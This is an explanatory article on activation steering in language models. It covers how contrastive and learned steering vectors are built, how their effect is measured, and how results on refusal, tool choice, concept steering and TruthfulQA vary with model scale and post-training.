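# How activation steering effectiveness varies with model scale and post-training

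## What is activation steering, and how is its effect compared across models?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, or list of numbers, to its intermediate computations while it runs. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, so switching off steering restores the original model. Researchers have used the technique to make chat models flatter their users more or less, to change how often they refuse requests, and to raise scores on mathematics tests. Because it is reversible and takes little compute compared with retraining, it is a candidate tool for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability on a task.

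Most published experiments use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with roughly one billion to seventy billion parameters. Researchers disagree about whether the results carry over to larger models and to post-trained models. Part of the disagreement is real, and part comes from measuring the effect in different ways.

### The operation

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.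 After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Steering uses this additive structure. At a chosen layer the experimenter replaces the stream h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number that multiplies it. A negative α pushes the other way. Later layers receive the sum in the same form as anything an earlier layer computed.

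Besides the vector v, the experimenter chooses a layer, a token position and a strength α. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried every layer of two chat models and found the effect concentrated in a narrow band, around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Methods also differ in the tokens at which they add the vector. *Activation Addition*, an early method, adds it at one position, whereas Panickssery's method adds it at every token after the prompt (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last token position. Two experiments with the same v and α can therefore add very different total amounts of v over a long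 answer.

Stronger steering works better only up to a point. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability that a steered model expresses a concept follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases, barely changing at first, then climbing steeply, then leveling off. The text also gets worse as strength increases, and Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers because larger ones visibly damaged the writing.

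### Where the vector comes from

A contrastive vector comes from comparing two sets of examples. Take an imaginary model whose residual stream is only two numbers wide, and three questions in which a user states a mistaken opinion. For each question the experimenter records the stream once with an answer that agrees with the user and once with an answer that corrects the user. Say the agreeing runs give (3, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 1), and the correcting runs give (1, 2), (0, 3) and (2, 1). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (2, 0). The second number varied with the subject of the question, and the averaging removed it. In general, for N pairs,

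v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two members of pair i. Now suppose the model meets a new question and its stream stands at (3, 4), on the agreeing side. With α = −1 the stream moves to (1, 4), on the correcting side. With α = +1 it moves to (5, 4), further towards agreement than any of the six examples.

Real streams are much wider. The four chat models that Raj (2026) compared in *How Far Can You Steer?* have streams of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, and a trait such as flattery corresponds to a direction across many of them rather than a single coordinate. The cancelling also depends on closely matched pairs. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions whose two versions differ only in the answer letter at the end, and read the activations at that letter. *VIAS* (2026) instead averages activations over all the tokens of a response.

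To make a learned vector, the experimenter freezes every weight in the model, inserts a vector of adjustable numbers, and trains only those numbers. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) puts one such vector at the end of every layer and trains the set by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, and training makes attempts that reach the correct answer more likely. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains its vectors to make a model imitate a better-trained version of itself. In both cases the vector is the same for every input and every token, and training sets its length as well as its direction, so there is no separate α to choose. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 wide, one vector per layer comes to 131,072 numbers.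 In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), training a vector at a single layer helped at most layers, but no single vector matched the full set when the model sampled its answers.

When a contrastive vector fails, the example pairs may be at fault, and a better vector may exist. A learned vector is trained directly on the score that the experimenter reports, so it comes closer to the best that a fixed addition can do. But that training also includes thousands of practice problems, so the vector's success shows that the model already had the ability only if a constant addition can amplify skills but not create them, which Sinii and colleagues state as a working assumption.

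### Which model, and what "larger" means

Developers release a model at several stages of training, and each released version is a checkpoint. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token over a very large body of text, so it continues a prompt without necessarily answering it. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. A reasoning-trained model has learned to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. An RL-trained checkpoint learned this through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. A distilled checkpoint learned it by imitating reasoning that another model wrote; the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, for example, are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Some checkpoints have had both kinds of training, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn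 When* (2025) places QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, in this group.

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which developers increase by adding layers and widening the residual stream. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has 96 layers, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32. Elhage and colleagues report that the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Larger models have usually been trained on more text too, because a large network trained on little data wastes much of its capacity, although some developers train every size in a family on the same corpus.

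Even within one family, models of different sizes come from separate training runs, so a trend with size also includes the effects of any differences in data and training recipe. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) note this limitation of their own regression on the Qwen3 models. The problem is worse across families, because a comparison of sizes can also be a comparison of training stages. Of the 17 models they tested, the Qwen models and one Phi model are base checkpoints and the others are instruction-tuned.

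### Four measures

Let U be a model's unsteered score on a test, S its steered score, R the score of a better-trained reference model, and M the highest possible score, all in percent.

- Gain in points = S − U
- Share of the gap recovered = (S − U) / (R − U)
- Headroom = M − U
- Usable range = the strengths α at which the wanted effect is at least some minimum and the damage to the rest of the output is at most some maximum

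Gain in points is the simplest of these measures, but it is limited by the model's starting score, so a model that already scores 95% cannot gain more than five points. The share of the gap corrects for the starting score but depends on the reference model. It can exceed 100% when the steered model beats the reference, and it is meaningless when there is no gap to close.

Suppose an experimenter steers a small and a large model from the same family and gets the following (the numbers are invented).

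| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score (U) | 40% | 80% |
| Steered score (S) | 52% | 88% |
| Reference model's score (R) | 70% | 90% |
| Headroom | 60 points | 20 points |
| Gain in points | 12 | 8 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 40% | 80% |

Steering's gain falls from 12 points in the small model to 8 in the large one, but the share of the gap it closes doubles. Both measures are correct, so a paper that reported only one of the last two rows would give an incomplete comparison. The share is also less certain for the large model. If the true reference score were two points higher or lower than measured, an ordinary error on a 500-question test, the large model's share would be anywhere from 67% to 100%, while the small model's would stay between about 38% and 43%.

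The same problem arises with behaviours, such as flattery, that have no correct answer. Experimenters commonly ask a two-choice question and record either the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour or the difference between the two answers' logits. Tan and colleagues plot the logit difference against several steering strengths and call the slope of the fitted line steerability. Unlike a probability, a logit difference has no upper limit. Raising the difference by 1 moves the probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. If larger models start out with firmer preferences, steering will appear to weaken with size when measured by probability, even if its effect on the logit difference stays the same.

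Defining a usable range requires two thresholds, and experimenters set them differently. Raj looks for the strength that shifts the behaviour most while accuracy on three general-knowledge and reasoning tests falls by no more than 1, 3 or 5 points. Under the 1-point limit, no tested strength qualified for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, so their usable range was empty. The limit also covers only the tests the experimenter includes. Settings that met the 3-point limit still lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average on 64 grade-school mathematics problems, though with so few problems the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

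### What a fair comparison holds equal

1. Strength relative to activation size. Since the residual stream's typical length differs from model to model, one value of α can be a shove in one model and a nudge in another. In the toy example the stream (3, 4) has length 5 and v has length 2, a relative strength of 0.4; in a model whose streams have length 20 the same push would be 0.1. The usual remedy is to report η = |α|·‖v‖ / r, where ‖v‖ is the vector's length and r is the average length of the unsteered stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes further and scales the push to each token's own stream. In the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues steered, the raw vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's length, with no clean relation to size. They add that equal relative strength does not guarantee an equal effect on the computation.

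2. Relative layer depth. Layer 13 is well into a 32-layer model and near the start of a 96-layer one, so Raj compares layers by the fraction ℓ / (L − 1), where ℓ is the layer's number, counting from zero, and L the number of layers. The fraction does not settle the choice by itself. The best layers in Raj's Llama and Mistral models lay between about 0.35 and 0.52 of the way up, and in the Qwen model between 0.63 and 0.70. Each model needs its own search.

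3. Tuning effort. Large models are expensive to run, which tempts experimenters to search them less thoroughly, and a thinner search makes steering look weaker. Wu and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of layer and strength on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and six on those of 24 billion or more, and for that reason decline to compare success rates between the two groups. With learned vectors the equivalent is the amount of training and the care spent on its settings.

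4. Prompt format. Instruction-tuned models expect a template that marks off the user's turn from the model's, and base models do not. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from the same examples in seven formats and found that the results often pointed in quite different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Average performance was nonetheless much the same across formats, in the one 7-billion-parameter model they tested. Raj gives each model its native template, which keeps the meaning of the task constant while the literal text varies.

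5. Held-out test items. An experimenter who tries thirty layers and reports the best will report some luck along with the effect, unless the reported score comes from questions that played no part in the choice. Panickssery and colleagues picked their layers on the same 50 questions per behaviour that they used for testing. Tan and colleagues set aside 40% of each dataset for building the vector, 10% for choosing the layer and 50% for the test, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes direction, layer, position and strength before scoring any test item. The bias can imitate a trend with size, because a model with more layers offers more chances of a lucky one. How much it matters depends on what the experimenter measures. When Raj froze his settings and moved to fresh questions, the average shift in behaviour hardly changed, from 12.5 points to 12.4. The promise of little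 damage held up far less well: of the 24 settings that had met the 1-point limit, only 9 both kept their effect and met the limit again.

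## Are larger models harder to steer?

Studies that vary model size have conflicting results. Steering a chat model toward or away from refusing requests had less effect on the larger Llama 2 models than on the smallest one. Steering a model's choice of tool worked more often on larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models than on smaller ones. A third study steered a single series of models under several settings, and the effect seemed to grow with size under one setting and collapse under another. None of these studies tested models with more than 72 billion parameters.

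### Refusal steering weakens in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested the three Llama 2 chat models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used Panickssery's contrastive method on two-choice questions in which the model must either decline a user's harmful request or comply with it. At each layer they built a vector pointing from complying toward declining and rescaled it to a standard length. They then added or subtracted this vector at every token position, one layer at a time, and recorded the change in the probability of the declining answer. They defined a model's peak effect as the largest change across all layers.

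The peak effect fell as the models got larger. Ali and colleagues summarised the fall with the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4·exp(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. At x = 7 the second term is 2.4 × exp(−2.94), or about 0.13, which gives y ≈ 0.21. At x = 13 that term shrinks to about 0.01 and y ≈ 0.09. At x = 70 it is practically zero and y ≈ 0.08. Read as changes in probability, these are shifts of 21, 9 and 8 points.

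The curve is not evidence of a scaling law. It has three adjustable constants and was fitted to three data points, which leaves no data to test its shape, and a curve of this form can fit almost any three decreasing values. It also fails for models below about 2.3 billion parameters, where it gives a change in probability greater than 1, which is impossible. The three points show a 12-point drop between 7B and 13B, then almost no further drop between 13B and 70B, a more than fivefold increase in size.

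This pattern also fits poorly with Ali and colleagues' suggestion that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it enters. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model. The three models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so roughly 19, 24 and 48 layers follow the best steering point. The 12-point drop came with five more layers after that point, and the next 24 layers came with a one-point drop.

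The choice of vector strength could produce a decline by itself. Ali and colleagues gave the vector one standard norm instead of scaling it to the norm of each model's residual stream, so the 70B model may have been steered less strongly relative to the size of its activations. They leave scaling up the vector for larger models, and adding it at several layers, to future work.

The other factor is how likely the models are to refuse before steering. In all three models, steering away from refusal changed the answers much more than steering toward it. Ali and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that teaches chat models which requests to decline. A model that already refuses nearly everything can't be steered much further toward refusal. If the larger models also start with a higher probability of refusing, a vector with the same effect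 on the logits would change their probabilities less.

Choosing the best layer using the test questions favours the model with the most layers, which biases the comparison against the finding.

### Tool choice and concept steering improve with size

The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Wu, Zhao and Chen). Language models can call tools, which are outside functions such as a weather service or a calendar. Wu, Wang and colleagues gave each model a list of 15 invented tools and a request, such as a question about the weather in Tokyo. They wrote the start of the model's answer so that the next thing it wrote would be a tool's name.

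They built each vector by averaging the residual stream at the last prompt token over two example requests for each tool, then subtracting tool A's average from tool B's. They did not use the test request to build the vectors. They added 0.7 times this difference once, at the last layer and the last prompt token, and counted a success when the model then wrote B's full name. The 15 tools make 210 ordered pairs. Without steering, models with at least 1B parameters named tool B in at most 3% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

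The success rate rose with size in the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 models, from 45% at 0.6B to 69% at 1.7B, 71% at 4B, 77% at 8B and 78% at 14B. The Gemma 3 models show a similar rise. The researchers also tested the base version of each Gemma 3 model, under a looser rule that counts only the first token of the name.

| Gemma 3 size | Instruction-tuned, full name | Instruction-tuned, first token | Base, first token |
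|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 7% | 27% | 27% |
| 1B | 31% | 54% | 27% |
| 4B | 56% | 83% | 48% |
| 12B | 73% | 100% | 55% |
| 27B | 78% | 100% | 84% |

Success rates level off near 78% because of how the test is designed. Four of the tools have names that begin with *get*, and a vector added at the last layer changes only the first token the model writes. The model then finishes the name by itself, usually with the wrong *get* tool. At most 165 of the 210 pairs (79%) can therefore succeed, and the 27B Gemma model reached 163. The 27% in the table also comes from the shared word, since a model that begins every answer with *get* matches 56 of the 210 targets without responding to the vector.

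The trend is nearly the same when only the pairs that each model gets right without steering are counted, with success rates of 32%, 58%, 73% and 78% from the smallest model to the largest. This check matters because part of the rise could reflect small models that cannot do the task. Unsteered, the 1B Gemma model named the correct tool in only 112 of the 210 pairs, against 196 for the 4B model and all 210 for the two largest.

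Steering strength matters much more than model size. In a smaller test with 20 pairs per setting, Wu, Wang and colleagues varied the steering multiplier. At 0.7, the four Gemma models from 1B to 27B switched 45%, 95%, 95% and 100% of pairs, which looks like a rise with size. At 0.5, the rates were 30%, 0%, 20% and 50%, with no clear order. At 2.0, all four models reached 100%. The 0.6B Qwen model also went from 50% at 0.7 to 100% at 2.0. On this test, the smaller models mostly needed stronger steering, except the 270M model, which never responded at any strength.

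The margins of error are also wide. Each target tool appears in 14 of the 210 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and resampling both tools and requests gives intervals of about 20 points either way. The interval runs from 35% to 77% for the 4B Gemma model and from 57% to 96% for the 27B model. All the models were tested on the same pairs, so their ordering is more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest, but small differences among models above 4B mean little.

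Base models were harder to steer than instruction-tuned ones at most sizes, but the gap was smallest at 27B. Under the first-token rule, it was 27 points at 1B, 35 at 4B, 45 at 12B and 16 at 27B. The full-name counts available for base models also show a smaller gap at 27B than at 4B. Steering switched 27% of pairs in the 4B base model and 56% in its instruction-tuned version, compared with 62% and 78% at 27B. On the airline tools from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, steering worked better on the 27B base model than on its tuned version, at 97% against 77% under the looser rule.

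Steering also worked over a narrower range of strengths in base models. In the strength test, the 4B base model peaked at 80% with a multiplier of 1.0 and fell to 65% at 3.0, whereas its tuned version stayed at 100%. The comparison is imperfect because the tuned models were given their chat template and the base models a plain prompt. At the last layer, the steering directions of tuned models align with the output direction of the target name 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly as those of base models.

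The rise with size largely disappears on real tools. On 30 pairs of τ-bench airline tools, full-name success for Gemma 3 was 60% at 1B, 57% at 4B, 70% at 12B and 47% at 27B. On ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, it was 17%, 37%, 30% and 33%. These figures are noisy, since one pair changes a rate by more than three points, and generous, since the test requests also helped build the vectors. ToolBench again has names that share a first word, and steering moved nearly every call into the right group of interfaces but to the right member of the group only about a third of the time. Pairs with nearly the same meaning, such as sending an email and sending a message, never switched. In the three models tested on longer lists, full-name success fell from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150.

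*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives weak evidence in the same direction. Billa tested five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained these base models on the same text at every size, so differences in data cannot explain a trend among them. For each pair of opposing answers, such as *Europe* and *Asia* or *even* and *odd*, Billa built a steering vector by contrasting prompts that call for one answer with prompts that call for the other. Billa then added the vector on prompts that call for the non-target answer and measured how much the target word's probability rose.

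Billa mainly wanted to predict which concepts would respond to steering. He passed the residual stream at each layer directly through the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers, and measured how often the top-scoring token was the correct answer. A concept's score is the highest such share at any layer. He counted concepts with a score above 0.1 as "steerable", so his count is a prediction rather than a tally of successful steering.

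| Pythia size | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts forecast as steerable, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average score | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Average measured rise in probability, in points | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Correlation between score and measured rise | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The forecasts, which stop at 2.8B, rise steadily with model size, but the measured effects do not. The average effect grew about 3.4 times between the smallest and the largest model, as Billa reports, but it had already reached its highest value at 410M and did not grow further from there to 6.9B, a seventeenfold increase in size.

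The threshold also misclassifies some concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, an even-or-odd concept scored 0.27 and steering moved its probability by less than one point, while a big-or-small concept scored 0.07 and its probability moved by more than two. In the smallest model, the score tracked real steering only loosely (last row of the table). The Pythia series supports the conclusion that larger models represent more of these concepts in a form that their output step can read directly, with a small and uneven gain in steering.

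### Matching strength and layer across sizes

The audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of model size from the effect of how steering is measured. They tried to make models talk about a concept such as Paris. They built each vector by subtracting activations on neutral sentences from activations on sentences about the concept, added it while the model continued a neutral prompt, and looked at which words became more likely.

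The first experiment used a simple pipeline on the Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B, with the raw vector, a fixed multiplier and a fixed layer, and measured the effect by the probability of the concept's first token. The effect rose with each increase in model size. A reader could easily mistake this for an ability that emerges with scale.

They then changed the pipeline in three ways. They set the vector's length to a chosen fraction of the residual stream's length. Instead of the first-token probability, they measured the log-probability of words tied to the concept (*Paris*, *France*, *Eiffel*) minus that of words tied to a matched control such as Tokyo, so that a general disturbance of the output would not count as success. They also chose the layer and strength using some concepts and scored steering on the others. Any one of these corrections was enough to remove the trend.

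The choice of layer and strength could also make larger models look harder to steer than they are. With steering applied two-thirds of the way through each model and the steering vector scaled to the norm of the residual stream, the share of concepts that passed all the controls was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest. With layer and strength chosen on held-out concepts, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. Every model in the series did best with steering about 80% of the way through, so the fixed layer was too early for all of them.

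With these corrections, the effect on the contrast rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). The average effect is about 12 on the same scale, and the models span about four and a half doublings, from 0.6B to 14B, so the interval is consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 3.3 over the series. The researchers say that ruling out a slope of this size would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

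Even that interval is probably too narrow. It comes from resampling concepts while keeping the five models fixed, so it doesn't account for scatter between models of neighbouring sizes. The effect fell from 17.2 at 1.7B to 6.9 at 4B, then rose to 13.2 at 8B.

Steering still worked on all five of the larger models that Wu, Zhao and Chen tested. The effect was +5.5 for Mistral-Small (24B), +22.9 for Gemma-2 (27B), +4.9 for Qwen3 (32B), +4.5 for Llama-3.1 (70B) and +7.1 for Qwen2.5 (72B), and every 95% interval lay above zero. The effect on Qwen3 was about the same at two levels of numerical precision, so the compression needed to fit large models into memory does not seem to change it.

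Four of these models have a smaller relative in the same study. The Llama-3.1 effect fell from 11.0 at 8B to 4.5 at 70B, and the Qwen3 effect fell from 13.1 at 14B to 4.9 at 32B. The Mistral effect fell slightly, from 7.0 to 5.5, while the Gemma-2 effect rose from 21.0 at 9B to 22.9 at 27B. Taken at face value, these results suggest that steering is weaker in larger models outside the Gemma family, but the researchers do not draw that conclusion because they searched fewer settings on the larger models. Their caution is reasonable, although the search did include the layer that worked best in every Qwen3 model up to 14B. If the search understated the effect in larger models, it more likely missed the best strength than the best layer, because it tried only strengths of half, one and two times the residual stream's norm and left out the weakest and strongest ones tried on the smaller models.

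The concept being steered mattered about as much as the model. In the 8B Qwen3 model, the average effect was +20.4 for objects and +7.5 for abstract ideas. A study that steers one behaviour across several model sizes, as the Llama 2 study did, cannot show whether its trend holds for steering in general or only for that behaviour.

### How much of the variation does size explain?

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) took a wider sample, running three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5B to 70B parameters. Only one method, the function vector, adds a vector to the residual stream. To build it, they ran the model on prompts with ten worked examples of a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite. They picked the attention heads (components that carry information between token positions) that contributed most to correct answers and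 summed their average outputs. Adding this sum to the residual stream should make the model perform the task on a prompt without examples.

The second method, the task vector, overwrites the residual stream at one layer with a state recorded from a prompt with five examples. The third, DoLa, leaves the activations unchanged and favours next tokens whose probability is higher at the last layer than at an earlier one.

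Function vectors and task vectors were tested on 11 word tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation, to see how much of the model's five-example accuracy they could recover when the prompt had no examples. With the default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in 20% of model-task combinations. After a search over layers, eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads, they did so in 52%. Task vectors did so in 35%. Even after the search, function vectors failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of combinations. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best setting on the 50 test items themselves, and the search covers 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model.

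Size explained little of this spread for function vectors. Some small models responded well, and the 27B Gemma 2 model did especially badly. Task vectors worked more consistently in larger models, and all seven models tested at 13B or above responded reasonably well. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' numbers of layers and attention heads, widths, vocabularies and context lengths, and found no pattern that distinguished the models that responded from the rest.

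Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in base models, especially where the base model had done badly, and the advantage was larger when the vector included more attention heads. Task vectors worked the same or worse after post-training, so the study contradicts the general claim that post-training makes models easier to steer.

The original DoLa paper reported results only for first-generation Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In their main results, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% on Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% on Pythia 6.9B, left five models unchanged and lowered three. None of the three largest models improved. Llama 2 70B fell from 37% to 34%, Llama 3 70B stayed at 35%, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. On FACTOR, which tests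 whether a model can pick the factually correct continuation of a text, Llama 1 gained five points and every other model changed by three points or less.

Some of DoLa's original advantage also came from its scoring, which added up positive scores token by token and so favoured long answers. An unsteered Llama 1 7B with 20 added to every token's score got the same 32% on TruthfulQA as DoLa. DoLa's weak results on large models are not direct evidence about adding vectors, but they show that a method can look general when its developers have tested it on only one model family.

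### Why the trends disagree

The five studies differ in nearly everything except that they vary model size.

| Study | What steering changes | Measure | Strength | Result as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Refusing or complying, in chat models | Change in answer probability | One standard length | Falls from 7B to 13B, then nearly flat to 70B |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Which tool the model calls, in tuned and base models | Share of calls switched | 0.7 times the raw difference | Rises until it meets the test's ceiling |
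| Billa | A one-word answer, in base models | Change in word probability | The raw difference | Forecasts rise, measured effect uneven |
| Wu, Zhao and Chen | Words about a concept, in mixed models | Contrast of log-probabilities | Fraction of stream length, chosen on held-out concepts | No detectable trend up to 14B, still positive at 72B |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Performing a word task without examples, in mixed models | Share of five-example accuracy | Best of eight, for function vectors | No consistent pattern for function vectors |

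Steering strength probably explains the largest part of the disagreement. Success follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases, so one fixed strength can fall below the steep part in one model and above it in another. The tool-choice data show this directly, with success rising across the Gemma models at one multiplier and not differing at a higher one. The Llama 2 study tested only one strength. Its standard-length vector moved the 7B model most, but the 70B model might be just as steerable with a longer vector.

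The steered layer matters too, as does the amount of computation after it. Wu, Wang and colleagues steered at the last layer, where no later layer can weaken or cancel the vector. Ali and colleagues found their best effect less than halfway through the layers. If larger models do tend to cancel steering in later layers, this would affect refusal steering but not last-layer tool steering, so both trends could be correct. Research on recovery from steering examines that possibility more directly. Steering at the last layer is also close to raising the score of the target tool's name. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that a vector built only from the output weights of the tool names did at least as well there, and that the tool vector switched more calls only in the middle layers.

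The two results also differ because the models started from different behavior. Before steering, a chat model has a strong, deliberately trained preference about harmful requests, which steering has to overcome. The tool-choice models almost never named the target before steering, which left room for success rates to range from 0 to 79%, and a more capable model is better at completing a call once steering has chosen its first word. Small models may fail the tool-choice test because they are poor at calling tools, and large chat models may resist steering in the refusal test because they are good at refusing, neither of which is a general effect of size.

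Comparisons across families also mix models at different training stages, and training stage can matter more than size. In the tool-choice data, instruction tuning added 45 points to the 12B Gemma model under the first-token rule, whereas going from 4B to 27B among the tuned models added 17.

In the evidence so far, steering keeps working up to 72B, and no study shows a general decline with size once strength and layer are matched. Steering may still weaken with size in some model families. In the audit, the Llama-3.1 effect more than halved between 8B and 70B under a matched scale of strength, which is consistent with the decline Ali and colleagues saw in Llama 2. To check whether that earlier decline is real, a study could run a refusal test on the same three Llama 2 models, with several strengths set relative to the residual stream and the layer chosen on separate questions. None of the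 five studies ran this test, and none measured whether steering makes models more accurate on harder problems such as competition mathematics, rather than just changing their answers.

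## Do gains on truthfulness and knowledge tests hold up on larger and newer models?

The best-known gains from steering are on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, show similar gains, but the gains on Qwen 2.5 are five points or less. There is less evidence on larger models. In one comparison of Llama 2 chat models, the 13B model gained slightly more than the 7B model. On general knowledge tests, steering raised the scores of one weak early model but lowered those of a stronger, newer one.

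### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens.

In the test's multiple-choice form, a model is right when it gives the true answer a higher probability than any false one. In the open-ended form, the model writes its own answer, and two other language models trained for the job judge whether the answer is true and whether it is informative. A model could get a perfect truth score by replying "I have no comment" to every question, so the main measure, true × informative, combines the two judgements.

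### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered individual attention heads in LLaMA-7B, a base model. Their premise was that a model may hold the right answer internally and still write the wrong one.

1. They ran the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with true or false answers and recorded each head's output at the last token.
2. For each head they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from this output whether the answer is true. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%.
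3. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each one they computed a contrastive direction pointing from false answers to true ones.
4. While the model wrote its answer, they pushed each chosen head along its direction at every token.

The change to the residual stream at a given layer is

h′ = h + α Σ Qₖ σₖ θₖ

where θₖ is the direction for head k, σₖ is how much that head's output normally varies along it (one standard deviation), Qₖ is the matrix that writes the head's output into the stream, and α is the steering strength. Nothing in the sum depends on the question, so the method amounts to adding one fixed vector per layer. The best values of α were 15 to 20, which is a very large push for a single head. A push of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed the score, so the direction matters.

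Steering raised the share of true answers from 31.6% to 54.5% and lowered the share of informative ones from 96.7% to 93.3%. Li and colleagues chose the attention heads and directions using half of the questions and tested on the other half. Two other runs in the same paper, with different setups, reached 45.1% and 49.1% true, so the gain on this one model ranges from about 14 to 23 points.

The method worked even better on two instruction-tuned models made from LLaMA-7B. The share of true answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6% in Alpaca and from 55.6% to 88.6% in Vicuna.

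Gains on TruthfulQA are weak evidence that steering brings out knowledge, because they mix corrected misconceptions with evasions. In one category, each question describes a lesser-known person and gives the first name, which can lead the model to name someone famous. Steering turned 8 of the 23 answers in this category from false to true, but none of the eight gave the right name. Asked for the surname of a Michigan graduate called Elon, the steered model wrote a short biography of Elon Musk, which the judge accepted as true. In other cases it declined to answer. The gains on superstitions are more convincing, because the steered model often denied the superstition outright.

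### Gains on newer models

In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the method in two ways and called the result ACT. They sorted the questions into groups with similar true-minus-false directions and gave each group its own directions. They also steered more strongly when a probe rated the current activation as less truthful. The table compares their results with those of Li and colleagues. The last column shows the gain divided by the headroom (100% minus the unsteered score).

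| Study | Model | Checkpoint | Unsteered, true × informative | Steered | Gain in points | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Base | 30.5% | 42.3% | 11.8 | 17% |
| | Alpaca 7B | Instruction-tuned | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.6 | 48% |
| | Vicuna 7B | Instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 74.0% | 22.5 | 46% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Base | 23.1% | 42.3% | 19.2 | 25% |
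| | Llama 2 7B | Base | 31.1% | 38.1% | 7.0 | 10% |
| | Llama 3 8B | Base | 31.2% | 41.7% | 10.5 | 15% |
| | Alpaca 7B | Instruction-tuned | 35.1% | 44.5% | 9.4 | 14% |
| | Vicuna 7B | Instruction-tuned | 46.5% | 52.3% | 5.8 | 11% |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Instruction-tuned | 48.6% | 65.5% | 16.9 | 33% |

Only rows from the same study are comparable, because two laboratories' results for the same model can differ by more than the results for two different models. Alpaca gained 32.6 points in one study and 9.4 in the other. When Wang and colleagues ran the original method on LLaMA-7B, the model gained 6.8 points instead of 11.8.

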